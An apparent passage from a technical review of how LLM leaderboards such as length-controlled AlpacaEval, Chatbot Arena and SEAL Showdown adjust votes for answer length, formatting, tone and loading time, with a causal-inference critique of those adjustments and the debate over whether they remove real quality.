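The first term is the difference in overall strength. In the second, $d_x$ is how much longer $m$'s output is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_m$ is how much extra length helps this particular model. The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty. $h_x$ is high where the baseline does badly, and $\psi_m$ determines how much $m$ benefits from that. Including difficulty explains some of the variation in the judge's verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise. It isn't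 a confounder here, since every model answers the same 805 instructions.

To predict the win rate at equal length, the researchers delete the length term and average over the instructions:

$$100\cdot E_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,h_x)\big].$$

Suppose a model has $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$ and $\phi_m=0.8$, and the third term is zero for a given instruction. Without the length term, the model wins with probability 40%. If its output is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds $0.8\times0.76$, or 0.61, which raises the probability to 55%. The formula also preserves two useful properties of a win rate: a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

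A joint regression over all the models first estimates the difficulty term $h_x$, and then each model gets its own regression with $h_x$ held fixed. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the other models' scores. However, the difficulty estimates become outdated unless someone refits them, and Dubois and colleagues thought this wasn't worth doing constantly.

They tested the method on several models, using the same requests for brevity and detail. These requests had moved GPT-4's raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but after length control it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The controlled score still fell by 8 points when GPT-4 had to be concise, perhaps because the short answers left things out, or because the tanh curve fits very short answers badly. The range for Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, narrowed from 13.7–24.6% to 23.0–23.7%. Length control removed almost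 everything Mixtral had gained by giving more detail, including any gain from useful detail.

The leaderboard changed a good deal. An older version of GPT-4 with short outputs rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long outputs that had been trained on preference data fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward long outputs.

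#### What the correlation with Chatbot Arena proves

Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

Even if the correlation with Arena had certainly improved, that would not show that the bias was gone. The Arena ranking in this comparison came from ordinary votes, and later in 2024 LMSYS found that those votes favored longer answers too. Suppose a model's strength with human voters is $s+\ell$, where $s$ is its substance and $\ell$ is its gain from writing at length, and the judge model gives length three times as much weight, for a score of $s+3\ell$. Raw judge scores then differ from the human ones by $2\ell$. Scores with no length effect differ by only $\ell$,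 in the other direction, so they agree better with the voters. The higher correlation indicates that the judge gave length more weight than people did, but it can't show how much weight people should have given it. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features.

#### Truncated answers

Controlling for length creates a new way to game the ranking. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's outputs down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered outputs had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but an unrestricted regression raised it to 25.9%. In these data, short answers always lose and answers of normal length win, so the regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at equal length.

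Their remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large values of $\phi_m$. The regression can then reduce its error with less penalty by giving the model a low strength than by giving length a huge effect, so it uses length only for what strength can't explain. This lowered the cheating score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The researchers found no perceptible effect on models that weren't cheating.

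They also tried two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate, which is a form of stratification, averages the model's win rate where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate where it wrote less. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncating |
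|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Stratification does so badly against truncation because it weights small and large strata equally. If a cheat leaves 20 long answers intact and they win 90% of the time, while the other 785 all lose, the raw win rate is 2.2% but the balanced win rate is 45%. The balanced win rate can also be unstable for models that don't cheat, if their answers are rarely longer than the baseline's.

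Normalising is crude, but it performed surprisingly well and was more robust to truncation than the regression. Its main drawback is that the result is no longer a win rate, so A's score against B and B's score against A need not add up to 100%. That is tolerable for a quick internal check, but the regression is preferable for a published number.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has hundreds of models playing each other instead of one baseline, and human voters instead of a judge model. LMSYS gave each vote $i$ a vector of style differences $Z_i$ alongside the usual vector $X_i$, which has a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and zeros elsewhere. The log-odds that the left model wins are

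$$X_i^\top\xi+Z_i^\top\gamma.$$

In the 2024 version, $Z_i$ had four entries, for tokens, headings, bold phrases and lists. Each has one coefficient in $\gamma$, shared by every model and every prompt in the regression. LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features and got these coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
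| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

When features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Elo points. That is more than the gap between the first and fifteenth models on the text board in November 2026. An answer with one standard deviation more lists than its rival gains about 5 points. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length isn't in the regression, so most of the apparent reward for lists is due to the greater length of the answers that contain them.

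Controlling for length alone is probably not enough, because formatting also affects the rankings. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th without style control, 14th after controlling for length alone, 8th after controlling for Markdown alone, and 10th after controlling for all four features. How far a model moves depends on both the coefficients and how unusual the model's style is, so a model that uses little formatting can gain a lot even when the coefficients are small.

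Grok-2-mini fell furthest among the leading models, from 6th to 18th, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th. On difficult prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS presented these changes as separating style from substance, but it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown because of its caveat about length and quality.

The coefficients themselves seem durable. LMArena found them fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

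### Tone and emoji

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the same regression to emotional style by adding the number of emoji and a five-level rating of tone, from very negative to very positive. Tone can't be counted directly as tokens can, so Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the ratings. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and classify only the chatbot's tone.

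Controlling for these features lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking, and raised Claude 3.7. Positive tone correlated with more wins even when the regression did not include formatting. In direct comparisons, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena's explanation is that people sometimes ask a chatbot to roast them, and prefer one that does it to one that hedges. In those conversations, the tone is part of the request. A regression that uses the same coefficient for a tone in every conversation makes the same adjustment for a rude answer whether the user wanted rudeness or help with taxes. Controlling for tone might be sensible for factual questions, but for roleplay, jokes or consolation,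 it removes part of what the user asked for. Arena acknowledges a similar problem, that positive answers may simply be better.

### Waiting time on Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, collects votes during ordinary use of its own chat application. The application occasionally shows a user who is talking to one model a second, anonymous answer from another model and asks which is better. Scale AI's regression therefore includes a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation, as well as an intercept for any advantage of appearing on the left. It also includes the differences between the two answers in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time.

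Length was strongly associated with winning. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. More surprisingly, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, or that an unmeasured factor explains the association.

The extra time some models spend reasoning before they answer is an obvious candidate for that unmeasured factor. On Showdown's harder prompts, the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones. For these models, part of the association between waiting and winning may come from better answers, and controlling for loading time would remove that part. With loading time as the only control, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the ordinary version fell only from 2nd to 4th. Loading time is a reasonable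 control for estimating how models would compare on hardware that made them equally fast, but a poor one for deciding whether extra reasoning is worth the wait.

With the full set of controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th, mostly because of its long answers, and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. o3 often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, and Scale AI showed users that text without asking the model for formatting. It can be reasonable to ignore formatting that a different instruction might have fixed, but a customer who uses o3 through the same interface will get the plain text.

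Scale AI bootstraps its scores to get intervals and defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. GPT-5 Chat was alone in first place in September 2025 because the bottom of its interval, at 1105.3, was just above the top of Claude Opus 4.1's, at 1102.6. That 2.7-point gap is small compared with the changes from adding or removing a style feature.

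### How the designs differ

| Choice | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | SEAL Showdown, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A version of GPT-4 | Website visitors | Users in the middle of a chat |
| Opponents | One fixed baseline | Many models | Many models |
| Style features | Length | Length, headings, bold, lists | Length, Markdown elements, loading time |
| Scaling | tanh of standardised difference | Difference over sum, normalised | Difference |
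| Style coefficients | One for each model | Shared by all models | Shared by all models |
| Other terms | Instruction difficulty | None | Position, model already in the chat |
| Result | Win rate at equal length | Strength | Strength |

Sharing the coefficients across models is probably the most consequential of these choices. Suppose models P and Q are equally good at equal length, and both write answers one unit longer than everyone else's. P's extra length is useful and raises its log-odds of winning by 0.40, while Q's is rambling and raises them by 0.10. If the shared coefficient is 0.25, style control subtracts 0.25 from both, which is too little for P and too much for Q. P ends up 0.30 ahead, or about 52 Elo points. Someone who wants to reward useful detail might not mind, but the regression was meant to compare P and Q at equal length and has not done so.

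AlpacaEval avoids this by fitting a separate coefficient for each model, but each coefficient has to be estimated from only 805 comparisons, using whatever variation there is in the lengths of that model's answers. If those answers are always much longer than the baseline's, they provide little information about what would happen at equal length. Separate coefficients also let a developer influence the correction applied to its own model, which is why truncation worked. With a shared coefficient, one model's votes are a small part of the total, so they can't change the correction much.

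A compromise is to fit a common length effect and give a model its own effect only when its votes strongly support a difference. The same could be done for types of task, since voters have little reason to value headings equally in a poem and in a tutorial.

The additional terms on Showdown are less controversial than its style features. A model doesn't choose whether its answer appears on the left, so its quality can't affect votes through position. Arena made corrections of this type in May 2026, after it began counting votes from battles that interrupt a chat with a single model. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and any model from the same developer as the one in the earlier chat, so it added a term for each. These terms use the same algebra as style control but avoid the risk of over-adjustment that comes with controlling for length, because the conditions they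 describe are set before either model answers.

The effect of style control on a ranking is easier to interpret from average win rates than from logistic coefficients. AlpacaEval's raw and controlled figures are both average win rates on the same instructions, so the difference between them is a predicted change in win rate. Arena's strengths are logistic coefficients, so part of any change in them may come from noncollapsibility. An analyst using Arena's method can get average win rates by setting the style differences to zero, predicting each vote and averaging the predictions.

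### What the leaderboards show by default

Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as part of the ranking method, but not every leaderboard uses it. In Arena's published dataset of past and present rankings, the text, vision, search and document boards each have versions with and without style control. The boards for code, images and video have only a version without it.

The search board has shown the uncontrolled version by default since 26 August 2025. Arena said that style had different effects in search than in chat, and that it would use the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking while it studied these effects. Its changelog records no reversal up to 26 October 2026.

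The text board most likely shows the style-controlled ranking by default, though the evidence is indirect. Arena would have had little reason to announce an exception for search if uncontrolled rankings had been the norm. In 2026, the Hugging Face user andreferretti complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that the dataset was missing a Gemini model in the site's top 10. The user apparently took the site's ranking to be the style-controlled one, and an Arena maintainer updated the data without disputing this.

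When Showdown launched in September 2025, its main leaderboard applied all three style controls. The technical report also included an uncontrolled ranking for comparison. A model's ranks on Showdown and on Arena's text board therefore reflect different corrections as well as different voters, and only Showdown's correction removes an advantage for slow answers.

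## When the adjusted ranking can be read as a causal effect

A style-controlled strength estimates a controlled direct effect only if real answers, once someone had matched their style, would win the share of votes that the regression predicts. *Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled Direct Effects* (2020) gives three general conditions for this. For length, with $V(m,\ell)$ as before the vote for an answer by model $m$ at length $\ell$, they are:

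1. Consistency. An answer that comes out at length $\ell$ unprompted gets the vote it would have got if someone had set its length to $\ell$.
2. Sequential ignorability. Given the facts $X$ about the prompt and voter, $V(m,\ell)$ is independent of which model answered. Given $X$, the model and any measured content $C$, it is also independent of the length the answer actually had.
3. Overlap, also called positivity. Each model has some chance of writing at the lengths under comparison.

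Padding an answer and adding a missing step can both bring it to 300 words, so consistency requires the analyst to specify which change they mean. Random pairing satisfies the part of ignorability that concerns the model, but the part that concerns length is much harder to defend. Ordinary style control includes no measure of content, so it is valid only if length is as good as random among one model's answers to similar prompts.

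A regression also needs the right shape for the style effect, and features that measure what their names suggest.

These conditions are for the controlled direct effect, and the natural direct effect requires additional ones. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) sets out Pearl's conditions, one of which is that the vote for A's answer at a given length is independent of the length B's answer would have had. No experiment can check this directly, because a single answer can't come from both A and B.

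### Causes of both length and votes

Both models in a battle answer the same prompt for the same voter, so a hard prompt can't by itself make one model win. But the two answers can differ in ways that affect both length and votes. One may refuse, contain an error, or work through the problem while the other only states a result. *What Wins a Vote?* lists correctness and refusals among the differences it could not measure.

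Let $A$ be 1 if model A wrote the answer and 0 if model B did, and let $U$ be how fully the answer works the problem out. For now, $U$ varies from prompt to prompt in the same way for both models. Length and the voter's score are

$$L=A+U,\qquad S=0.2A+0.5U.$$

Length has no effect on the score, and A has a direct advantage of 0.2 at any length. But $U=L-A$, so

$$S=0.2A+0.5(L-A)=-0.3A+0.5L.$$

A regression of the score on model and length will fit these data perfectly. It will also imply that length is valuable and that A is worse than B. Both conclusions are false, and collecting more votes won't correct them.

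The reason is easier to see with two answers of length 1. A writes one unit more than B for the same amount of working, so A's answer has $U=0$ and scores 0.2, while B's has $U=1$ and scores 0.5. Matching on length compares a bare answer from A with a worked one from B. Length is a collider:

- model → length ← working out → score

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) discusses this structure. An analyst can still estimate the total effect correctly by leaving the mediator out, but including it to estimate the direct effect introduces bias. The birthweight paradox arises in the same way.

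The example is extreme because working out explains all the variation in length within each model. If it explains only a share $s$, and the rest comes from habits that don't affect quality, the length coefficient is $0.5s$ and A's coefficient is $0.2-0.5s$. At $s=10\%$, A's advantage shrinks to 0.15. It becomes negative when $s$ exceeds 40%.

The bias can also go the other way. Some models ramble when they can't answer a question correctly, which makes bad answers longer. The length coefficient is then too low, and style control subtracts too little from wordy models' scores.

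These problems may not show in the output, where the fit can be good and the intervals narrow. A large drop in rank or a change of sign is a reason to look closer, but it also happens when the adjustment is right. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which education reduces smoking but raises breast cancer risk by other routes. Education raised the risk by 2 percentage points in total, and by 13 points after adjustment for smoking. Since nothing unmeasured affected both smoking and cancer in the simulation, 13 points is a reasonable estimate of the direct effect but a bad estimate of the total effect. Similarly, an excellent but terse model can lose the raw vote and still deserve to win when responses are equally long.

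A more useful check is to refit the regression after removing refusals, or after adding correctness ratings for a sample of answers. If the length coefficient falls noticeably, length was partly a proxy for refusal or correctness, and it may also be a proxy for other qualities that nobody rated.

### Measuring the missing cause

The obvious remedy is to measure $U$, for example by removing the formatting from each answer and then rating its correctness or counting how many of the necessary steps it contains. If $U$ has the same distribution for both models, adding it to the regression recovers A's advantage of 0.2, provided that length also varies for other reasons.

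But a better model will usually work out more problems. $U$ is then part of the model's contribution, and adding it to the regression removes that part along with the confounding.

Change the example so that A's answers contain 0.6 units more working on average, and extra words now earn a little on their own:

$$L=A+U+E,\qquad S=0.2A+0.5U+0.1L,$$

where $E$ is habit and varies as much as $U$ does within each model. At a fixed length, replacing B with A adds 0.2 directly and $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ through better working, so the controlled direct effect is 0.50. This takes it that A can fit the extra working into the same number of words.

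| Method | Estimated advantage of A at equal length |
|---|---:|
| Regression on model and length | 0.10 |
| Regression on model, length and $U$ | 0.20 |
| Sequential g-estimation | 0.50 |

Sequential g-estimation gets the right answer by using $U$ to estimate the effect of length and then leaving it out:

1. Regress the score on model, length and content. The length coefficient is 0.1.
2. Subtract $0.1L$ from every score.
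3. Regress what remains on the model, plus any facts about the prompt and voter, but not on content.

*Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) introduced political scientists to this method from biostatistics. The usual version assumes that the effect of length doesn't depend on content. That seems doubtful for chatbot answers, since an extra paragraph probably raises the score more when the explanation is correct than when it is wrong. Zhou and Wodtke (2018) propose regression-with-residuals, which can allow for this difference. It replaces $U$ with the part of $U$ that the model doesn't predict, here $U-0.6A$, and then needs only one regression for the score. A's coefficient in that regression is again 0.50.

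Step 2 subtracts from the outcome, but the log-odds of a single win or loss can't be observed. The simplest workaround is to code a win, tie and loss as 1, 1/2 and 0 and use linear regression on the differences between the two answers, which gives results in percentage points. This is a decent approximation when most win rates are far from 0 and 100%.

The main drawback is the need for content ratings. Human ratings are expensive, and errors in any ratings leave some of the confounding in place. A judge model is cheaper, but if it gives longer answers higher marks for correctness, its ratings mix style with content and reintroduce the confounding they were meant to remove.

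### How strong would the missing cause have to be?

An analyst who cannot measure $U$ can still calculate how strong its influence would have to be to change the conclusion. For example, a model might lead its rival by 20 Elo points in the raw ranking and write answers 0.8 standard deviations longer. With Arena's 2024 length coefficient of 0.249, style control subtracts $0.8\times0.249\times174$, or about 35 points, leaving the model about 15 points behind. The two would tie if the true effect of length were 0.144. The reversal therefore disappears if unmeasured causes that both lengthen answers and win votes account for more than 42% of the length coefficient.

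Whether 42% is a lot depends on the data. One way to judge is to compare the unmeasured causes with measured ones, as Cinelli and colleagues mention. If adding correctness ratings lowers the length coefficient by 10%, the unmeasured causes would have to lower it by about four times as much to undo the reversal. If correctness alone lowers it by 35%, the reversal is weak evidence.

Cinelli and colleagues recommend sensemakr, an R, Stata and Python package for sensitivity analysis of linear regressions. Acharya and colleagues include a sensitivity analysis for their own method, and *Sharp sensitivity bounds* derives limits on how much an unmeasured cause could change direct and indirect effects. These methods produce a range of answers rather than a corrected ranking, so the analyst still has to argue which part of the range is plausible.

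### Models that never write at equal length

Some models always write more than their rivals, so the log has no votes comparing their answers at equal length. The regression still produces a strength estimate for them by extending the fitted line to a length difference of zero. The confidence interval may be narrow because its calculation assumes that the line still holds there.

For example, a model that wins 60% of votes with answers always three times as long as its opponents' has a length difference of 0.5 on Arena's ratio scale, before normalisation. If one unit on that scale adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, the model would win 54% of votes at equal length. If a unit adds 1.0, it would win 48%. The model's own votes fit both figures equally well. When all models share one length coefficient, choosing between them depends entirely on other models' answers, and on the assumption that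 extra length has the same effect for this model as for the others.

This failure is easy to detect before fitting anything, by counting, for each model, the votes in which the two answers were within, say, 10% of each other in length. If there are only a handful, the leaderboard should mark that model's adjusted strength as an extrapolation.

If the analysis uses only votes near equal length, many of a wordy model's remaining votes will come from refusals, greetings and questions with one-line answers, which provide little evidence about the rest of its work. This restriction also doesn't account for the missing common cause. In the first example above, A is still 0.3 behind when the answers are exactly equal in length.

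Overlap can't hold for individual text answers, because hardly any answer appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore make the weaker assumption that preferences depend on a limited set of underlying features and that every combination of those features can occur. Even this sometimes fails. In one of their examples, professional questions nearly always get formal answers, so the votes provide little evidence about how much people would like informal ones.

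Filling these gaps requires different answers, because more votes of the same kind won't help. Developers could ask each model for answers of several lengths and collect votes on them. But an answer written to a 100-word limit may differ from one the model would have kept to 100 words without being asked.

### The shape of the style effect

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a reason to doubt that one length coefficient suits every conversation. People don't want answers that are too short or too long, and the best length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing. A straight line fitted to such data can slope up, slope down or lie flat, depending on which lengths are common.

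In the French votes, the association between style and winning varied with answer length and task. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer answers. An increase of one standard deviation in code blocks was associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding prompts and 6.1% lower odds on writing prompts, while the overall association was close to zero. The task figures are exploratory because tasks were assigned by simple keyword rules that had not been validated on these data, although a preference for code blocks in answers about code is unsurprising.

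Estimated coefficients also vary between arenas. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models with Arena's method, estimated a length coefficient of 0.169 from one stage of voting and 0.394 from another. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would lose 29 Elo points in the adjustment with the first estimate and 68 with the second. The 95% intervals (−0.036 to 0.370 and 0.242 to 0.559) overlap, and both include Arena's 0.249, so the true effects may be the same. But the estimates are too imprecise to treat one arena's coefficient as known in another.

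Using one length coefficient for all tasks when the effect of length varies changes rankings if models are wordy on different tasks. Suppose an extra unit of length adds 0.3 to a model's score in tutorials and subtracts 0.1 in summaries, with equal numbers of each. One model writes a unit more than its rivals in tutorials only, and another does so in summaries only. Adjusting with a pooled coefficient of 0.1 subtracts 0.05 from each model's average score. Separate coefficients would correctly subtract 0.15 from the tutorial writer's score and add 0.05 to the summary writer's. Pooling therefore misstates the gap between the two models by 0.20, or 35 Elo points.

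Checking the fit within bands of length difference, separately for each type of task, should reveal such problems. The analyst can then add a separate coefficient for each task, or replace the line with a curve, though each estimate will then rest on fewer votes. If a model's advantage changes with length or task, the analyst has to state which length and mix of tasks a published figure refers to.

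### Features that measure something else

Counts of Markdown elements can be wrong. *MedArena* counts a heading for each # sign, a list item for each hyphen or asterisk followed by a space, and bold text by its double asterisks. Taken literally, these rules count a third-level heading, which starts with ###, as three headings. They also count a bold phrase as a list item if a space follows it, because the last asterisk and the space match the list rule. They don't count numbered lists.

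*What Wins a Vote?* uses stricter patterns, such as one that requires the # signs to come at the start of a line. That pattern would still match comments in Python code unless the program removed the code first.

Random counting errors usually pull a feature's coefficient toward zero, which leaves some of the style effect in the models' estimated strengths. Systematic errors are worse because they adjust the wrong models' scores. For example, if the counter mistakes bold type for list items, a model that uses a lot of bold would lose points for lists it never wrote. It is worth checking the counts in fifty answers by hand.

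A feature can also be computed correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Many analysts measure varied vocabulary with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. In the French data, a higher ratio went with 26.3% lower odds of winning, which could be mistaken for a dislike of varied vocabulary. When the ratio was computed within 50-word windows, which makes it nearly unrelated to length, a higher value went with 16.8% higher odds.

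Strong correlation between features also makes their separate effects hard to estimate. If answers with one unit more length always have one unit more lists, a fit with coefficients of 0.30 for length and 0 for lists predicts exactly the same votes as a fit with 0.15 for each. This is harmless for most models, since the total adjustment is 0.30 either way. But a new model that writes answers one unit longer with no extra lists would lose 0.30 under the first fit and 0.15 under the second. That is a difference of 26 Elo points, and the data can't determine which fit is right.

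In real data the correlation is never perfect, but it still produces wide intervals and coefficients that change a lot between bootstrap samples or when another feature is added to the regression, as they do in the French arena. Penalising large coefficients makes them steadier, but the resulting split between length and formatting is only a convention. It is more honest to report the combined adjustment for both without saying how much of it is due to lists.

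### Coefficients that change without confounding or mediation

Analysts often judge a control by how much the model coefficients change when they add it. This is unreliable in logistic regression because of noncollapsibility.

Suppose the log-odds of winning are $0.5A+2Z$, where $Z$ is randomly 1 or −1, independent of which model answered. For example, $Z$ could be 1 when the prompt suits the opponent badly and −1 when it suits the opponent well.

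| | Win rate of B ($A=0$) | Win rate of A ($A=1$) | Gain | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $Z=1$ | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 points | 0.50 |
| $Z=-1$ | 11.9% | 18.2% | 6.3 points | 0.50 |
| Both together | 50.0% | 55.3% | 5.3 points | 0.21 |

A's advantage in log-odds is 0.50 for every prompt, but a regression that omits $Z$ gives about 0.21. Averaging over $Z$ moves the comparison to 50%, where a five-point gain is a smaller step in log-odds than it is near 10% or 90%. The overall gain in percentage points, 5.3, is still the average of the gains at the two values of $Z$, 4.3 and 6.3.

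The gap can be much larger. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example with a randomised treatment in which the odds ratio is 10 at every value of a covariate but about 1.6 overall.

Noncollapsibility is probably a minor problem for length control on arena votes, though. *Rothman diagrams* (2025) points out that it matters little unless the added variable strongly predicts the outcome and the effect of interest is large. If we replace the 2 in the example with Arena's length coefficient of 0.249, omitting $Z$ lowers A's coefficient only from 0.50 to 0.49. Shifts of dozens of Elo points under style control must therefore come mostly from something else, usually differences in the length of the models' responses.

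Content ratings, such as whether an answer is correct, may predict votes very strongly. Adding correctness to the regression could therefore move all the model coefficients further apart, even if correctness were unrelated to length. An analyst who adds such ratings should compare the average win rates predicted for the same prompts with and without them, rather than the coefficients.

### Randomising style

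Assigning style at random removes the need to guess at unmeasured causes, because a coin flip can't depend on how well an answer solves the problem. Formatting is easy to randomize, since an arena could flip a coin for each answer to decide whether to show it with its headings, lists and bold type or as plain text with the same words. Battles in which both answers were shown as plain text would then give the models' controlled direct effects for plain text, without any regression on style. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends a similar experiment.

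To learn whether formatting wins votes in general, one could show people the same answer with and without it. About 4,900 decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 52 to 48, far fewer than the 137,000 decisive votes in the French data. Testing each of the 116 models in that data separately would take about 570,000. Some visitors would also have to read worse-looking answers, which may be a problem for an arena that depends on volunteers.

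Length is harder to randomise. An arena can assign each model a random length target, but this measures the effect of the request, as did the requests for brevity and detail that Dubois and colleagues tried. To get closer to the effect of length itself, someone has to rewrite finished answers and check that nothing else changed.

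## Does the adjustment remove bias or real quality?

Suppose a model ends its instructions for bleeding a radiator by telling the user to check the boiler's pressure gauge, because bleeding can lower the pressure. The extra sentence makes the answer longer and better. If the sentence wins votes, style control will attribute part of the gain to length and remove that part from the model's score, even though the model earned it by giving a better answer.

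### The case against adjusting

The main objection to style control is that it routinely removes real quality. Warnings, exceptions and intermediate steps make an answer more complete but also longer, so adjusting for length favors models that leave them out. Formatting can also make an answer more useful, as the numbered steps did in the radiator example. Users get the length and formatting along with the content, so a leaderboard that adjusts for style doesn't rank the models as people actually use them.

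Education research supports the point about formatting. Textbook designers use headings, bold type and colour to draw attention to what matters, which researchers call signalling. Schneider and colleagues pooled 103 studies with 12,201 participants in a 2018 meta-analysis, which Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018) summarises for German teachers. Signals raised recall by 0.53 standard deviations and the ability to apply the material to new problems by 0.33. For headings and bold words in a text, the gains were 0.71 and 0.35. An effect of 0.53 means that about 70% of learners with signals remembered more than the average learner without them.

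Signals made almost no difference in mathematics, and blinking signals had a negative effect, though only three studies tested them. *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (2020) also notes that some individual experiments found no benefit. People spent longer on material with signals, which may explain part of the gain, and the gain may not carry over to arena visitors, who aren't studying for a test. Still, the evidence from 103 studies makes it hard to argue that headings and bold type are only decoration.

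The evidence that people value the content of longer answers is weaker. On *MedArena*, clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of their 1,571 votes. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The mix varied by task, with depth and detail making up 75% of the reasons for clinical documentation, and presentation and clarity making up 60% for communication with patients. Clear presentation is much of what makes a letter to a patient good. But clinicians who gave reasons may differ from those who didn't, and someone impressed by an answer's length might well call it "detailed".

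### The case for adjusting

Longer answers can also persuade people without helping them. In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, Smyth (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Although confidence isn't the same as a vote, voters who trust the longer answer more will probably choose it more often.

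Longer answers are also not reliably more correct. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between length and correctness on a set of programming problems to which four models had given both right and wrong answers. For Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was −0.62, so its shorter answers tended to be the correct ones. For the other three models, it was between −0.13 and 0.05. Preferring longer code on these problems would therefore have made a judge much less accurate on Claude 3 Haiku's answers and no more accurate on the other models' answers.

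Even if length is a good sign of completeness today, a leaderboard that rewards it gives developers a reason to pad answers, since lengthening a model's answers is much easier than improving its knowledge. The more they pad, the less reliable length becomes as a sign of content. Controlling for length weakens that incentive, though the truncated AlpacaEval answers showed that it can create a new one. Developers who penalise length in a reward model face the same trade-off.

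Comparing models at equal style can also be useful even if the result doesn't measure overall quality. *What Wins a Vote?* argues that controlling for length may remove some of the effect of completeness, because the two overlap, and that this is a defensible choice if the arena describes it as a choice. The objection that adjustment removes real quality applies much more strongly to a leaderboard that presents its adjusted ranking as a measure of quality.

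Both sides can be right about different answers, so they disagree mostly about how much of the advantage of long, formatted answers comes from making a good impression and how much comes from useful content. Someone who wants to discount the first but keep the second needs to know those amounts.

### Is length just information?

Hu and colleagues come down firmly on the side of content, at least for judge models. They write the quality of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ as

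$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x).$$

They define desirability, $D$, as the probability that the judge will accept the response. They measure information mass, $H$, by conditional entropy, roughly the amount of varied content the response contains given the instruction. To test the two parts, they had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions in different ways and judge the results against its own ordinary responses, which by definition have a 50% win rate against themselves.

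One group of tests changed desirability while keeping entropy about the same. Responses that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail won far less than half the time. Another test in this group repeated the ordinary response three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, and these responses also won less than half the time.

In the other tests, the researchers asked for brevity or for detail. Detailed responses had the highest entropy and won most often, while concise ones had the lowest and won least often. The researchers then wrote a single prompt meant to raise both parts of quality, instructing the model to "delve deeply into the core of the topic" and to be detailed, relevant and logical. With that prompt, GPT-4's win rate rose from 50.00% to 70.16%. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, rose from 34.32% to 56.50%, overtaking the baseline without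 any change to the model.

The tripled responses rule out the crudest kind of length bias, since GPT-4 wasn't just counting words. But text pasted three times is easy to spot, and padding that wins votes is probably less obvious, such as a restatement of the question or a smooth introduction that adds nothing. The unrelated-detail test comes closer to that kind of padding, but GPT-4 was still following an instruction to write badly.

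Entropy is also a doubtful measure of useful information. A paragraph on the history of central heating could add as much entropy to the radiator instructions as the advice about boiler pressure. Hu and colleagues can reply that irrelevant text lowers desirability, but they don't measure desirability separately from the judge's verdicts. Their theory can therefore accommodate almost any result, by attributing a longer response's win to more information and its loss to lower desirability.

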